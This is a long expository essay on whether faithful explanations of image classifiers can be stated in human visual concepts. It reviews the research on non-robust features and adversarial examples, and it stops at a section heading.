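# Can a faithful explanation of an image classifier be stated in human visual concepts?

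## The argument that human concepts must leave something out

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog or truck. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure runs the network on many labelled pictures and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible, so nobody writes the rules for recognising a cat. The resulting classifier can be very accurate even though the people who built it may not know why it labelled a given photograph "cat". Researchers in explainable AI try to explain these decisions, and many want to do so in terms that people already use for what they see, such as whiskers or a beak. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that, for classifiers trained in the usual way, an explanation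 that people understand cannot match everything the classifier does.

### From picture to class score

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of colour values. An encoder turns the grid into a list of numbers, called the latent representation, and a head uses that list to compute a score for each class. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score. If h is the encoder, g is the head and x is the picture, the classifier is f(x) = g(h(x)). A network has many layers, and researchers have some choice about where to divide them into encoder and head. They often split the network just before the last layer, because the head then only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get each score.

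The numbers in the list have no labels, and no single number has to mean "whiskers". Many researchers assume instead that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of all such lists. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They measure how strongly a concept is present in a picture by how closely the picture's latent representation aligns with the concept's direction.

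A concept-based explanation describes a decision as a weighted combination of such concepts. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for producing one. For the class "cat", a language model generates short phrases such as "pointy ears", "green eyes" and "whiskers". CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a phrase fits an image, rates each phrase against each region of a set of cat pictures. The method then looks for one direction per phrase, so that adding the directions in the proportions given by CLIP comes as close as possible to the encoder's output. For a new photograph, it estimates how much of each direction the latent representation contains. The user gets a list of phrases with a share for each. The method does not change the classifier.

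Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives a photograph a cat score of 10 and a dog score of 6, and that an explanation attributes 4 points of the cat score to whiskers, 3 to pointy ears and 2 to fur. The one point left over is the remainder, the part of the classifier's output that the named concepts do not account for. It looks minor for this photograph, because the cat score would still be higher than the dog score without it.

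An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed so slightly that people see no relevant difference, yet the classifier changes its answer. Anyone who has access to the network's internal numbers can calculate which tiny adjustment to each pixel lowers the cat score fastest, and make all the adjustments at once. In the invented case this might leave the contributions of whiskers, ears and fur where they were and push the unnamed point down to −5. The cat score drops to 4, the dog score is still 6, and the classifier answers "dog" for a picture in which everybody sees a cat. The named concepts still add up to 9, so the explanation still points to "cat". (Real cases are less tidy, since the change may also disturb the network's internal signal for whiskers.)

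### The conclusion of 2019 and its premises

Before 2019, researchers tended to treat adversarial examples as flaws, perhaps caused by the large number of pixels or by accidents of a limited training set. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the tiny changes in these images often act on patterns that do predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts equally well, including patterns people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern a non-robust feature if, roughly, it helps predict the label on ordinary images but a small permitted change can destroy or reverse it.

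In the closing section of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues conclude from this that "as long as models rely on" non-robust features, "we cannot expect to have model explanations that are both human-meaningful ...". A faithful explanation is one that matches what the classifier computes, whether or not it looks convincing. They do not make this claim about every possible classifier.

In their blog post on the work, also called *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues argue that an explanation of an ordinarily trained classifier must either show the non-robust features, which people will not fully understand, or hide them and not be fully faithful. Some explanation methods build in a preference for results that look natural to people. In the paper, they object that these methods produce clean pictures by hiding features the classifier uses to make predictions.

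Neither text numbers its premises, but the argument requires three, if "human visual concept" means a visual property that people can recognise in images and agree about:

1. The classifier's decisions depend partly on non-robust features.
2. No human visual concept stands for a non-robust feature.
3. A faithful explanation mentions everything the decision depends on.

Therefore no faithful explanation of these decisions uses human visual concepts alone.

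The conclusion follows from the premises. If a decision depends partly on a non-robust feature, as premise 1 allows, then by premise 3 a faithful explanation must mention that feature. By premise 2, no human visual concept refers to it. So a faithful explanation of that decision must contain a term that is not a human visual concept.

If the change to the image is truly invisible, even a combination of human concepts cannot stand for the feature in the way that "striped" and "horse-shaped" together pick out a zebra. Suppose people find the same whiskers, ears and fur in a photograph and in its adversarial copy. Any formula that takes only those judgements as input, however intricate, gives the same result for both pictures, so it cannot match a classifier that gives two different answers. This argument assumes that people are the judges of whether whiskers are present. A whisker detector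 built from the network's own latent representation may well respond differently to the two pictures, but it would then be an open question whether it still detects what people mean by whiskers.

The conclusion also applies only where premise 1 does. If only some of a classifier's decisions depend on non-robust features, the argument does not show that explanations of the others must leave something out. It also does not establish how much is missing, since it holds whether the remainder is one point in ten or nine.

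### Which premise to give up

Premise 1 is weaker than the slogan "not bugs but features" suggests, which makes it harder to attack. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a published reply to commenters, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) denied making two stronger claims that readers had taken from the paper: that adversarial examples can never be mere bugs, and that the dataset alone causes them. The argument needs neither claim, because it requires only that the classifier's outputs depend partly on predictive but non-robust patterns.

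Gorton and Lewis (2025) challenge the argument more directly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, which attributes adversarial examples to superposition. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so one feature can falsely activate another. If superposition causes adversarial examples, they are no longer evidence of an extra predictive pattern in the data, and premise 1 as worded loses much of its support. It is less clear how much this would help someone who wants explanations in human concepts. A decision that false activations can change still depends on something that a list of concepts such as whiskers and ears omits, and a defender of the argument could replace "non-robust features" with "interference between features" in the first two premises.

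One can also accept premise 1 for today's ordinary classifiers and build a classifier for which it is false. Ilyas and colleagues themselves recommend training that encodes human preferences about which features to use. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from worst-case altered images, discourages reliance on non-robust features. A concept bottleneck model goes further and predicts human-labelled concepts first, then predicts the class only from those. These replies don't refute the argument, because it applies only to classifiers for which premise 1 is true. The explanation is also no longer about the classifier that was in use once a newly trained predictor replaces it, as Akash and colleagues point out about bottleneck designs.

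Premise 2 has force only if a "human" concept must be something people can recognise and talk about. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, introduce concepts as properties people can understand, but their formal definition admits any function from images to numbers between 0 and 1. A non-robust feature, suitably rescaled, meets that definition, so premise 2 would be false simply because of how "concept" is defined.

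Any gap between human concepts and what the classifier detects may not be permanent. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He stresses that human concepts keep changing, and that nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago. Someone who wants to deny premise 2 can therefore propose that we learn what the classifier detects and name it. But people may be unable to perceive these features, not merely lack names for them. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, describes them as predictively useful "though inscrutable to humans", while Freiesleben treats it as an open question whether people could in principle come to understand them.

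Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes to the image one permits. When a reader on Reddit asked for an intuitive example of a non-robust feature, Ilyas (posting as andrew_ilyas) explained that "sky" is one if the permitted changes include swapping the background, although it is useful for telling planes from dogs. Sky is a human concept, so premise 2 cannot hold for non-robust features in general. It is plausible for features that invisibly small changes can flip, and the argument should be restricted to those.

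The remaining disagreement, over premise 3, is about what an explanation must tell its reader. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) grant that human-readable attributes may never fully explain a complex classifier. They explain a class such as "cat" as far as possible with labelled attributes like fur and paw, then add a small set of unlabelled features that the classifier also uses. This can be read as accepting the argument's conclusion, since the full explanation is not in human concepts alone. But if the labelled part by itself counts as a faithful explanation when it comes with a statement of how much it leaves out, then premise 3 is false.

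Akash and colleagues' result and the 2019 conclusion can both be true, because Akash and colleagues use a looser standard of faithfulness than premise 3. They describe their concepts as named, faithful and obtained without modifying the classifier, but they test faithfulness by whether inserting the concepts restores a prediction and deleting them damages it. They also say that their method recovers only a subset of the evidence that matters to the decision.

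### Unfaithful ten per cent of the time

The first public exchange on this point was in a Reddit thread where Ilyas answered questions about the paper. A reader, jklaise, accepted that explanations face a trade-off between being understandable and being faithful, but thought the paper showed that classifiers rely mostly on robust features, in which case a short explanation in human terms might still be sensible. The reader asked, "is an explanation method still worthwhile if it's not faithful 10% of the time?"

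Ilyas disputed the assumption but did not answer the question. He replied that the figure jklaise had in mind showed what a classifier does when it has only robust features to learn from, so it could not show which features a classifier relies on more when both kinds are available. After several more messages, he said that nobody could conclusively call either kind more important. Another participant remarked that people explain plenty of things they understand with less than 90% accuracy, but nobody addressed that point either.

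The question deserved an answer, though it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure. An explanation might fall a tenth short on every picture, as it does for the invented cat with one unnamed point, and still indicate the right class each time. Or it might be exactly right on nine pictures and badly wrong on the tenth, with no sign of which picture that is. Somebody checking a medical classifier could accept the first kind much more easily. Either way, calling an explanation with a known shortfall good enough means rejecting premise 3, that an explanation has to mention everything.

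Another participant, anarchistruler, argued that leaving out non-robust features is harmless for most purposes, because they change the classifier's answer only on adversarial examples, which hardly ever occur naturally, and that what an explanation should contain depends on its purpose. Ilyas replied that a method that works around these features is "really hiding something", and that whether hiding it is good or bad is a separate debate.

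PackedSnacks objected to how Ilyas judged a feature's importance. Suppose a simple model adds up a hundred features, some with large weights and some with tiny ones. An explanation that lists the large ones seems fair, but someone could flip the model's answer by giving a tiny-weight feature an absurdly high value, then complain that the explanation left it out. PackedSnacks thought such a flip showed little about what the model had learned, and proposed instead to remove features and measure how much worse the model performs. Ilyas held that features able to flip a classification are important enough to belong in any explanation of the model.

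"Depends on" has two senses in this argument. A decision can depend on a feature because changing the feature could change the answer, or because the feature contributes a lot to the answer on ordinary pictures. Adversarial examples establish premise 1 most directly in the first sense. Premise 3 is most believable in the second, since almost nobody expects an explanation to list everything that could have changed the answer. The argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense.

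## Non-robust features and the evidence that classifiers use them

Premise 1 holds only if real images contain non-robust features and classifiers use them. Ilyas and colleagues define these features with formulas, so both conditions can be tested.

### Usefulness before and after an attack

The definitions assume two classes, say cats and dogs. The label y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, rescaled so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. The letter E stands for an average over all images with their labels. A feature is *useful* if, for some ρ above zero,

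E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

This means that the product of the feature's value and the label, averaged over all images, is at least ρ. The product is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label. If there are as many cats as dogs, the average is the correlation between feature and label.

A useful feature is also *robustly useful*, or robust for short, if for some γ above zero

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

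Here δ is a change to the image, and the minimum is over all permitted changes. For each image, an adversary makes the permitted change that damages the feature most. The feature is robust if the average is still at least γ after these changes. A *useful non-robust feature* passes the first test, but its average after the attack is below zero.

In an invented example, a feature averages +0.3 on cats and −0.3 on dogs, so its usefulness is 0.3. If a permitted change to the image can shift the feature's value by at most 0.1, an attack can lower its usefulness only to 0.2, and the feature is robust. If a permitted change can shift the value by 0.5, its usefulness falls to −0.2, and the feature on average indicates the wrong class.

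Both tests average over a whole collection of images, so a feature can pass or fail them whether or not it affected the classifier's decision about a particular photograph. This limits their use in explaining single decisions.

### A case small enough to calculate

How far can an adversary shift a feature? Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, answered this for linear features, which multiply each number in the image by a fixed weight and add up the results. For these,

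robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖ / ‖a‖_Σ

Here a is the vector of weights, and ε is the maximum permitted length of the change. If that length is Euclidean, ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a. The last term, ‖a‖_Σ, is the standard deviation of the weighted sum across real images, so the formula subtracts more from a feature that varies little among them.

In a simplified example, an image consists of only two numbers, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the label. The first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5, and the adversary may make changes of length 0.5. The adversary can reduce the correlation of a feature that reads only the first number by 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.35. For a feature that reads only the second, the reduction is 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1, which leaves −0.4. The same change has a larger effect on the second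 feature because the average cat and the average dog are only 0.6 apart on the second number, compared with 2.4 on the first. Changing the second number by 0.5 therefore moves a typical cat most of the way to a typical dog.

Goh looked for features that are useful but not robust in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the task of telling trucks from frogs, he plotted the usefulness and robustness of each of the main directions of variation in the data. The directions that captured fine detail were less useful and less robust, and features that were useful but not robust seemed to be missing. However, he could construct such features in two ways.

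One way is to add up many weak signals. For example, a hundred uncorrelated numbers might each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of only 0.05 with the label. Each is almost useless alone, but their sum has a correlation of 0.5 with the label because much of the noise cancels out. The formula still subtracts 1, so the sum ends at −0.5. Goh considers this construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues have in mind.

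The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile one unrelated to the label, which exposes a flaw in the definition. Suppose the two-number image had a third number that was fragile and unrelated to the label, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. A mixture that drew 36% of its variance from the first number and the rest from the third would have a usefulness of 0.36 and a robust usefulness of about −0.45. By the formulas, it would be a useful non-robust feature, even though all its predictive power would come from the robust first number.

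If a classifier's non-robust features were all mixtures of this kind, such as a whisker detector contaminated with noise, premise 1 would be technically true but would matter little for explanations. Someone could still describe the predictive part as "whiskers" and dismiss the rest as error. Experiments therefore have to show that the fragile part is itself predictive.

### Two rebuilt training sets

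Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training data so that only some of its features still correlated with the labels, then checked what a new network could learn from it. They took this approach because they could not list the features of real photographs and sort them by formula.

To build what they call a robustified set, they first train a robust network adversarially. For each training picture, say a frog, they pick another at random, say a truck, and adjust the truck's pixels in 1,000 small steps until the robust network's latent representation of it nearly matches that of the frog. They label the adjusted picture "frog". The features that the robust network uses now have frog-like values. The truck's remaining features don't help a new network predict the label, because the truck was chosen at random.

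They build the non-robust set the same way, but with an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one. The adjusted pictures tend to still look like the pictures they started from, so a person might see a truck labeled "frog".

New networks, trained on each set in the ordinary way, then had to classify the real CIFAR-10 test pictures, first unaltered and then under attack:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
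|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original set | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original set | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A change of 0.5 is very small. It alters each colour value by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps when spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

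Classifiers trained in the ordinary way on the robustified set had some resistance to attack, whereas ordinary training otherwise gives them none. Ilyas and colleagues infer that the data, and not only the training method, contribute to classifiers' vulnerability. The resistance may be weaker than it looks, however. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested networks trained on such sets against a stronger battery of attacks and found only limited robustness.

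The last row is more interesting for premise 1, because a network scored 87.68% after training on pictures that mostly don't look like their labels. Networks with a different architecture gave the same results, so the score did not come just from copying the first network's internal weights. But the procedure transfers everything the ordinary network responds to, robust or not, and does not limit how much the pixels may change, so the non-robust set is poor evidence about non-robust features in particular.

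### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues' other experiment does limit how much each picture can change. They take a training picture of a cat, choose a target class, say dog, and change the picture by no more than 0.5 so that an ordinarily trained network classifies it as a dog. They then label it "dog". Once they have done this for the whole training set, nearly every picture looks mislabelled to a person. They train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

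They made two versions. In the random set, they drew a target class at random for each picture. In the deterministic set, the target was the class after the original one in the list, so all pictures of one class received the same wrong label. They ran both on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, for which they merged 203 categories from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

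| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test set keeps the proportions of the merged categories, because 118 of the 203 are dog breeds. A classifier could not learn that shortcut from the deterministic set, where dog pictures are labeled as another class, but CIFAR-10 still gives the clearer comparison. The CIFAR-10 result also holds on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, with accuracies of 55% for the random set and 44% for the deterministic set.

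Engstrom and colleagues explain why this result counts against the view that adversarial examples are mere flaws. The second network recognised many real dogs although its training set contained hardly any correctly labelled ones. The tiny changes must therefore have contained something that also occurs in real pictures of dogs. If they had only exploited a quirk of the first network, unrelated to real dogs, learning that quirk would not have helped the second network on unaltered photographs.

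The first network changed its answer when the patterns changed, so it is sensitive to them. The second could classify real photographs after learning from the patterns, so the patterns are predictive. Together, these results support premise 1, which requires patterns that are both predictive and this easy to flip.

### Why the deterministic set is the better evidence

The random set has a weakness. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspects that the second network learns partly from faint traces of robust features that the attack adds to the pictures.

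Engstrom and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that the attack can move by 0.1. When labels are assigned at random, the average of feature times label is 0. The attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards each picture's new label, which raises the average to 0.1. This correlation is weak but has the right sign, so a network that learns it will classify unaltered cats and dogs correctly using a robust feature.

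With deterministic targets, the same arithmetic shows that robust features can only lower the second network's score on the real test set. If every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the feature starts with an average of −1, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A network that learns from this feature will label real cats as dogs, so any success it has on the real test set must come from something else.

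Goh measured the leakage with a classifier that could use only ten linear features, which he had shown by calculation to be robust. Its accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test pictures was 23.5% after training on the random set and 6.81% after training on the deterministic set. The second figure is below chance, as expected from the arithmetic. He calls 23.5% a weak lower bound because a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can. He concludes that the deterministic result is better supported, and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of it.

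As a control in the original paper, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both sets with changes computed from an adversarially trained network. These changes should act mainly on robust features. Networks trained on the new random set scored 25.2%, close to Goh's figure, while those trained on the new deterministic set scored 5.8%. Part of the 63.3% is therefore probably leakage. Engstrom and colleagues accept the objection and reply that it was a main reason for making the deterministic set.

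The result on the deterministic set also addresses Goh's complaint about the definition. If the first network's fragile features were all mixtures of a robust useful part and a fragile useless part, an attack too small to flip the robust part would flip only the useless one. The new network would then learn to connect the robust part with the wrong label, and it would fail on real photographs. It scored 43.7%, so at least some of the fragile patterns are predictive on their own. Goh had noticed this himself and was surprised that the experiment separates two cases that the formulas treat as the same. He and Engstrom and colleagues agree that there is still no definition that separates them.

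The experiment shows that the predictive patterns carry information about the class. It does not show what the patterns are, in particular whether they are features in their own right or a by-product of overlap between other features.

### When the two kinds of feature disagree

A network can learn the labels in the deterministic set in two ways. It can learn that cat-shaped things are labeled "dog", a consistent rule that is just as learnable from scratch as the true one, or it can learn from the tiny changes, which contain dog-like patterns. A network that has learned from shapes will classify a real, unaltered cat as "dog", while one that has learned from the tiny patterns will classify it as "cat".

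Appendix D.6 of Ilyas and colleagues' paper compares robust and non-robust features on CIFAR-10. In this test, the non-robust features lead to the correct labels and the robust features lead to shifted ones. The network's answers matched the correct labels for 43.7% of test pictures, the shifted labels for 16.2%, and neither for the rest. When an adversarially trained network had supplied the changes, the result reversed, with 5.8% matching the correct labels and 65.5% the shifted ones.

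When both signals were available and equally consistent with the labels, the ordinarily trained classifier relied more on the one that people cannot see. But the training set was artificial. Over 100 steps, an attack had strengthened the non-robust patterns in each picture until the first network firmly classified it as the target. Natural photographs have not been altered this way, and the patterns may well be fainter and less regular in them. The 43.7% and 16.2% therefore do not measure what share of an ordinary classifier's decisions rests on each kind of feature.

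### Medical images and training without labels

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical image datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT scans. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached 59.24% on the tissue slides (guessing gives 11%) and 81.62% on the pneumonia X-rays (guessing gives 50%).

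These results extend the finding to a field where explanations matter a great deal. Goh's objection also applies to them, because robust features may have leaked into the relabelled pictures and the study had no deterministic set to rule this out. The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, and all the classifiers were convolutional networks, the older type of image network that scans a picture with small filters. Mouton and colleagues expect similar results for higher resolutions and for transformers, the newer type, but have not tested either.

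Li and colleagues doubt that the patterns should be called features. Ilyas and colleagues had tested usefulness only in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues argue that a feature that really captures something about the image should also be useful when a network learns in other ways. They trained encoders on the robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches the encoder to match altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each encoder's output and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieves with ordinary pictures.

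Across these methods and supervised learning, the robustified pictures supported at least 79.1% of normal performance, while the non-robust pictures supported as little as 30.7%. Similarly, adversarial examples often fooled other supervised networks, even those with a different architecture, but rarely fooled networks trained by another method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

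The comparison puts the non-robust pictures at some disadvantage. Each is a faint pattern laid over an unrelated photograph. The pattern is useful only for predicting the label, so a training method that ignores labels does not reward an encoder for preserving it. Premise 1 does not require non-robust features to be useful for every purpose. It concerns classifiers trained in the usual way, and for those the patterns do predict the class, whether or not they are shortcuts. The findings of Li and colleagues do limit how far one can generalise, because many recent vision systems use encoders trained without class labels, and results from supervised networks do not automatically apply to them.

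### Other signals that people cannot read

People also fail to notice predictive patterns other than non-robust features. Any picture combines gradual changes of brightness across the frame with rapid changes from one pixel to the next. When only the most rapid changes are kept, people see a blank grey picture, but a network trained and tested on such pictures can still choose the right class out of ImageNet's thousand about half the time. Engstrom and colleagues, who were sent this finding as a comment on their work, welcomed it as another case of learning from data that look meaningless. However, amplifying the contrast makes these patterns visible, so people miss them partly because the eye is not sensitive enough.

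Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, instead removed most of each picture. They repeatedly blanked out the pixel that the classifier's confidence depended on least, until only 5% of the pixels were left, in their original colours. Three common networks trained on whole CIFAR-10 pictures classified these remnants almost as well as the full pictures. One of them, a ResNet18, scored 94.76% on the remnants and 95.17% on the full pictures. With a random 5% of the pixels, it scored about 10%, no better than guessing. Four people who classified a sample of the remnants left by the procedure were right 19.2% of the time.

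New networks trained only on the remaining pixels did about equally well on the remaining pixels of test pictures, so these scattered pixels do predict the class. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy. The ImageNet pixels that sufficed for a confident answer were often near the border of the picture, outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza, they were on the edge of the plate and the table behind it.

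Two things limit what we can infer from this. First, the classifier's own confidence determines which pixels are kept, so their arrangement may encode the answer the classifier had already reached. A second ResNet18 that differed from the first only in its random starting values correctly classified just 25.8% of the first one's pixel subsets, which suggests this is happening. Second, pixels that are enough for a decision on their own are not necessarily the ones the classifier uses when it has the whole image.

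These remnants also don't fit the formulas' definition of non-robust features. Nobody altered the remaining pixels, and Carter and colleagues found the same problem in an adversarially trained network. A classifier can therefore resist tiny changes and still respond to evidence that means nothing to people. This further supports the argument about explanations, and would do so even if someone explained all adversarial examples away.

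Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, ran a comparable search over frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns of repetition in a picture. They looked for small groups, about 5% of all frequencies, that are enough for a network to recognise a class, and found them for some ImageNet classes in both convolutional networks and transformers. The most extreme case was the class "window screen", which a ResNet18 recognised in 66% of complete pictures but in 94% of pictures reduced to the selected frequencies.

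Most of these groups correspond to textures, though, and people can see and name a texture such as wire mesh. The classes with strong shortcuts also held up better than other classes under a simple adversarial attack. These shortcuts are probably not non-robust features, and they show that a signal that looks obscure when described in frequencies may have an ordinary name.

### From "can learn from" to "does rely on"

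Changing a pattern tests whether a classifier is sensitive to it, and showing the pattern alone tests whether it is enough for a correct answer. Testing whether the classifier relies on the pattern requires removing it from ordinary pictures and measuring how much accuracy drops, roughly as PackedSnacks proposed.

Recent work on large vision models mostly concerns how sensitive they are to changes in the image. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports attacks on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two openly available models that answer questions about pictures. Nearly invisible changes lowered the accuracy of both. Under stronger attacks, LLaVA lost up to 36 percentage points, while Llama 3.2 Vision levelled off at a loss of about 10. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI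 and Meta that turn pictures into latent representations for other programs to use. Everyday edits such as JPEG compression or a change of brightness disturbed these representations enough to lower the accuracy of classifiers built on them. These results show that newer and larger models are still fragile, but not whether the disturbed patterns were predictive, which is what the relabelled training sets were designed to test.

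Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, directly measured how much networks rely on particular cues, though these were cues that people can see. They suppressed one cue at a time and compared how much accuracy networks and twenty human participants kept. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they destroyed local shape by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the patches, it kept 28%. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%, and the more recent convolutional network ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%.

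The smoothing in this study also removes about half of a picture's fine, high-frequency detail. If the ResNet-50 had depended mainly on such detail, it should have lost more than a fifth of its accuracy. This suggests that the network relies mostly on visible structure to classify ordinary photographs, or at least easy ones, because Burgert and colleagues chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had already classified with great confidence. The test does not isolate non-robust features, some of which may survive smoothing.

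The accuracy lost through adversarial training gives another estimate. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.25% to 90.83%. Mouton and colleagues found losses of between 2 and 12 percentage points on the medical sets. These losses are sometimes a fair guide to how much non-robust features add to a classifier's accuracy, but not to how much an existing classifier relies on them. A network that cannot use them can learn to make more use of the robust features, so the loss may understate the original network's reliance. The loss may also overstate it if adversarial training makes robust features harder to learn.

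The strength of the evidence for premise 1 varies with the meaning of "depends on". If the premise means that changing predictive but fragile patterns can change the classifier's answer, the deterministic experiment establishes it for ordinarily trained convolutional classifiers on CIFAR-10 and makes it very likely for similar classifiers elsewhere. The evidence is thinner for transformers and for encoders trained without labels. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that some architectures may never learn a non-robust feature present in the data.

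Premise 1 is plausible but unproven if it means that these patterns contribute a substantial part of the score on ordinary pictures. The drop in accuracy under adversarial training suggests that they contribute something, and Burgert and colleagues' results suggest that visible cues matter more. Neither finding measures the patterns' share of the score in a typical decision. In the invented cat example from the previous section, one point out of ten was unexplained, and no measurement so far shows whether that share is too high or too low.

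## Whether non-robust contributions are separate features or interference between features

A tiny change to a photograph of a cat can raise a classifier's dog score. The experiments with relabelled training sets showed that such a change can carry information about real dogs. It could do so in several ways, each with different consequences for an explanation in human concepts.

The change may have added a pattern that occurs in pictures of dogs but is unrelated to ears, fur or anything else people see there. If so, human visual concepts don't cover the pattern. Explanations of ordinary photographs in those concepts would also be incomplete, because the pattern helps the classifier label those photographs too.

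The perturbation may instead have altered a fragile part of something familiar, such as the fine texture of a dog's nose. The word "nose" is too coarse to describe this, because the classifier responds to a detail that can change while the nose still looks the same to people.

A third possibility is interference between features in superposition. Even if every feature in the network had a name, a reader could not tell from the names alone that a hundred unrelated features, each slightly more active, had together affected the classifier as a dog would.

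Finally, the change may simply exploit an error that is specific to one network and that natural photographs rarely trigger. An explanation of an ordinary decision is then complete without mentioning that error.

### Errors that only one network makes

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) deliberately created plain errors. He trained a target network on CIFAR-10 and ten more networks of the same design from different random starting values. He then searched for image changes that made the target network choose a particular wrong class while the other ten still chose the right one. To test whether other networks shared the weakness, he showed the changed images to a newly trained network not used in the search. He also used these images to repeat the deterministic experiment with its shifted labels.

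| Type of change | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Accuracy on real pictures after training on the relabelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Nakkiran's changes could be up to 2.5 in length, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used. A network trained on his pictures learned to match the visible shapes to their shifted labels, and it gave the shifted label for 70.8% of real test pictures. The changes therefore contained almost nothing about the target class that a new network could learn.

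Errors like these can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. In another experiment, Nakkiran used pictures that were all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can solve this task even if every pixel is changed by up to 0.9. He trained a deep network on 10,000 of the pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the training data, which suggests that memorising the wrong labels made it fragile.

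Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results, which do not contradict their thesis. They added that Nakkiran had strengthened the link between fooling other networks and being useful for training, because a new network learns nothing from changes that fool no other network.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested how often an ordinary attack exploits a plain error. They attacked one network and measured how much the same change affected four others that they had trained in the same way. They classed an example as a bug if the other four hardly reacted. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful examples were bugs when the attack was weak. With larger changes, most examples affected the other networks too.

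Bugs were also easy to remove. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked pictures, as they had the training pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong class 95.1% of the time, but examples designed not to fool other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct class. An error that disappears when someone crops the picture rarely matters for an ordinary photograph, so an explanation of ordinary decisions can usually ignore it.

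Fragile patterns may also cause mistakes on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test pictures that robust networks classify better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that cause the standard networks to make mistakes. Such pictures alone prove little, because any two classifiers will each do better on some pictures. But if the attribution is correct, an explanation of these mistakes has to mention something people cannot see, even though nobody altered the pictures.

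### Fragile details of familiar things

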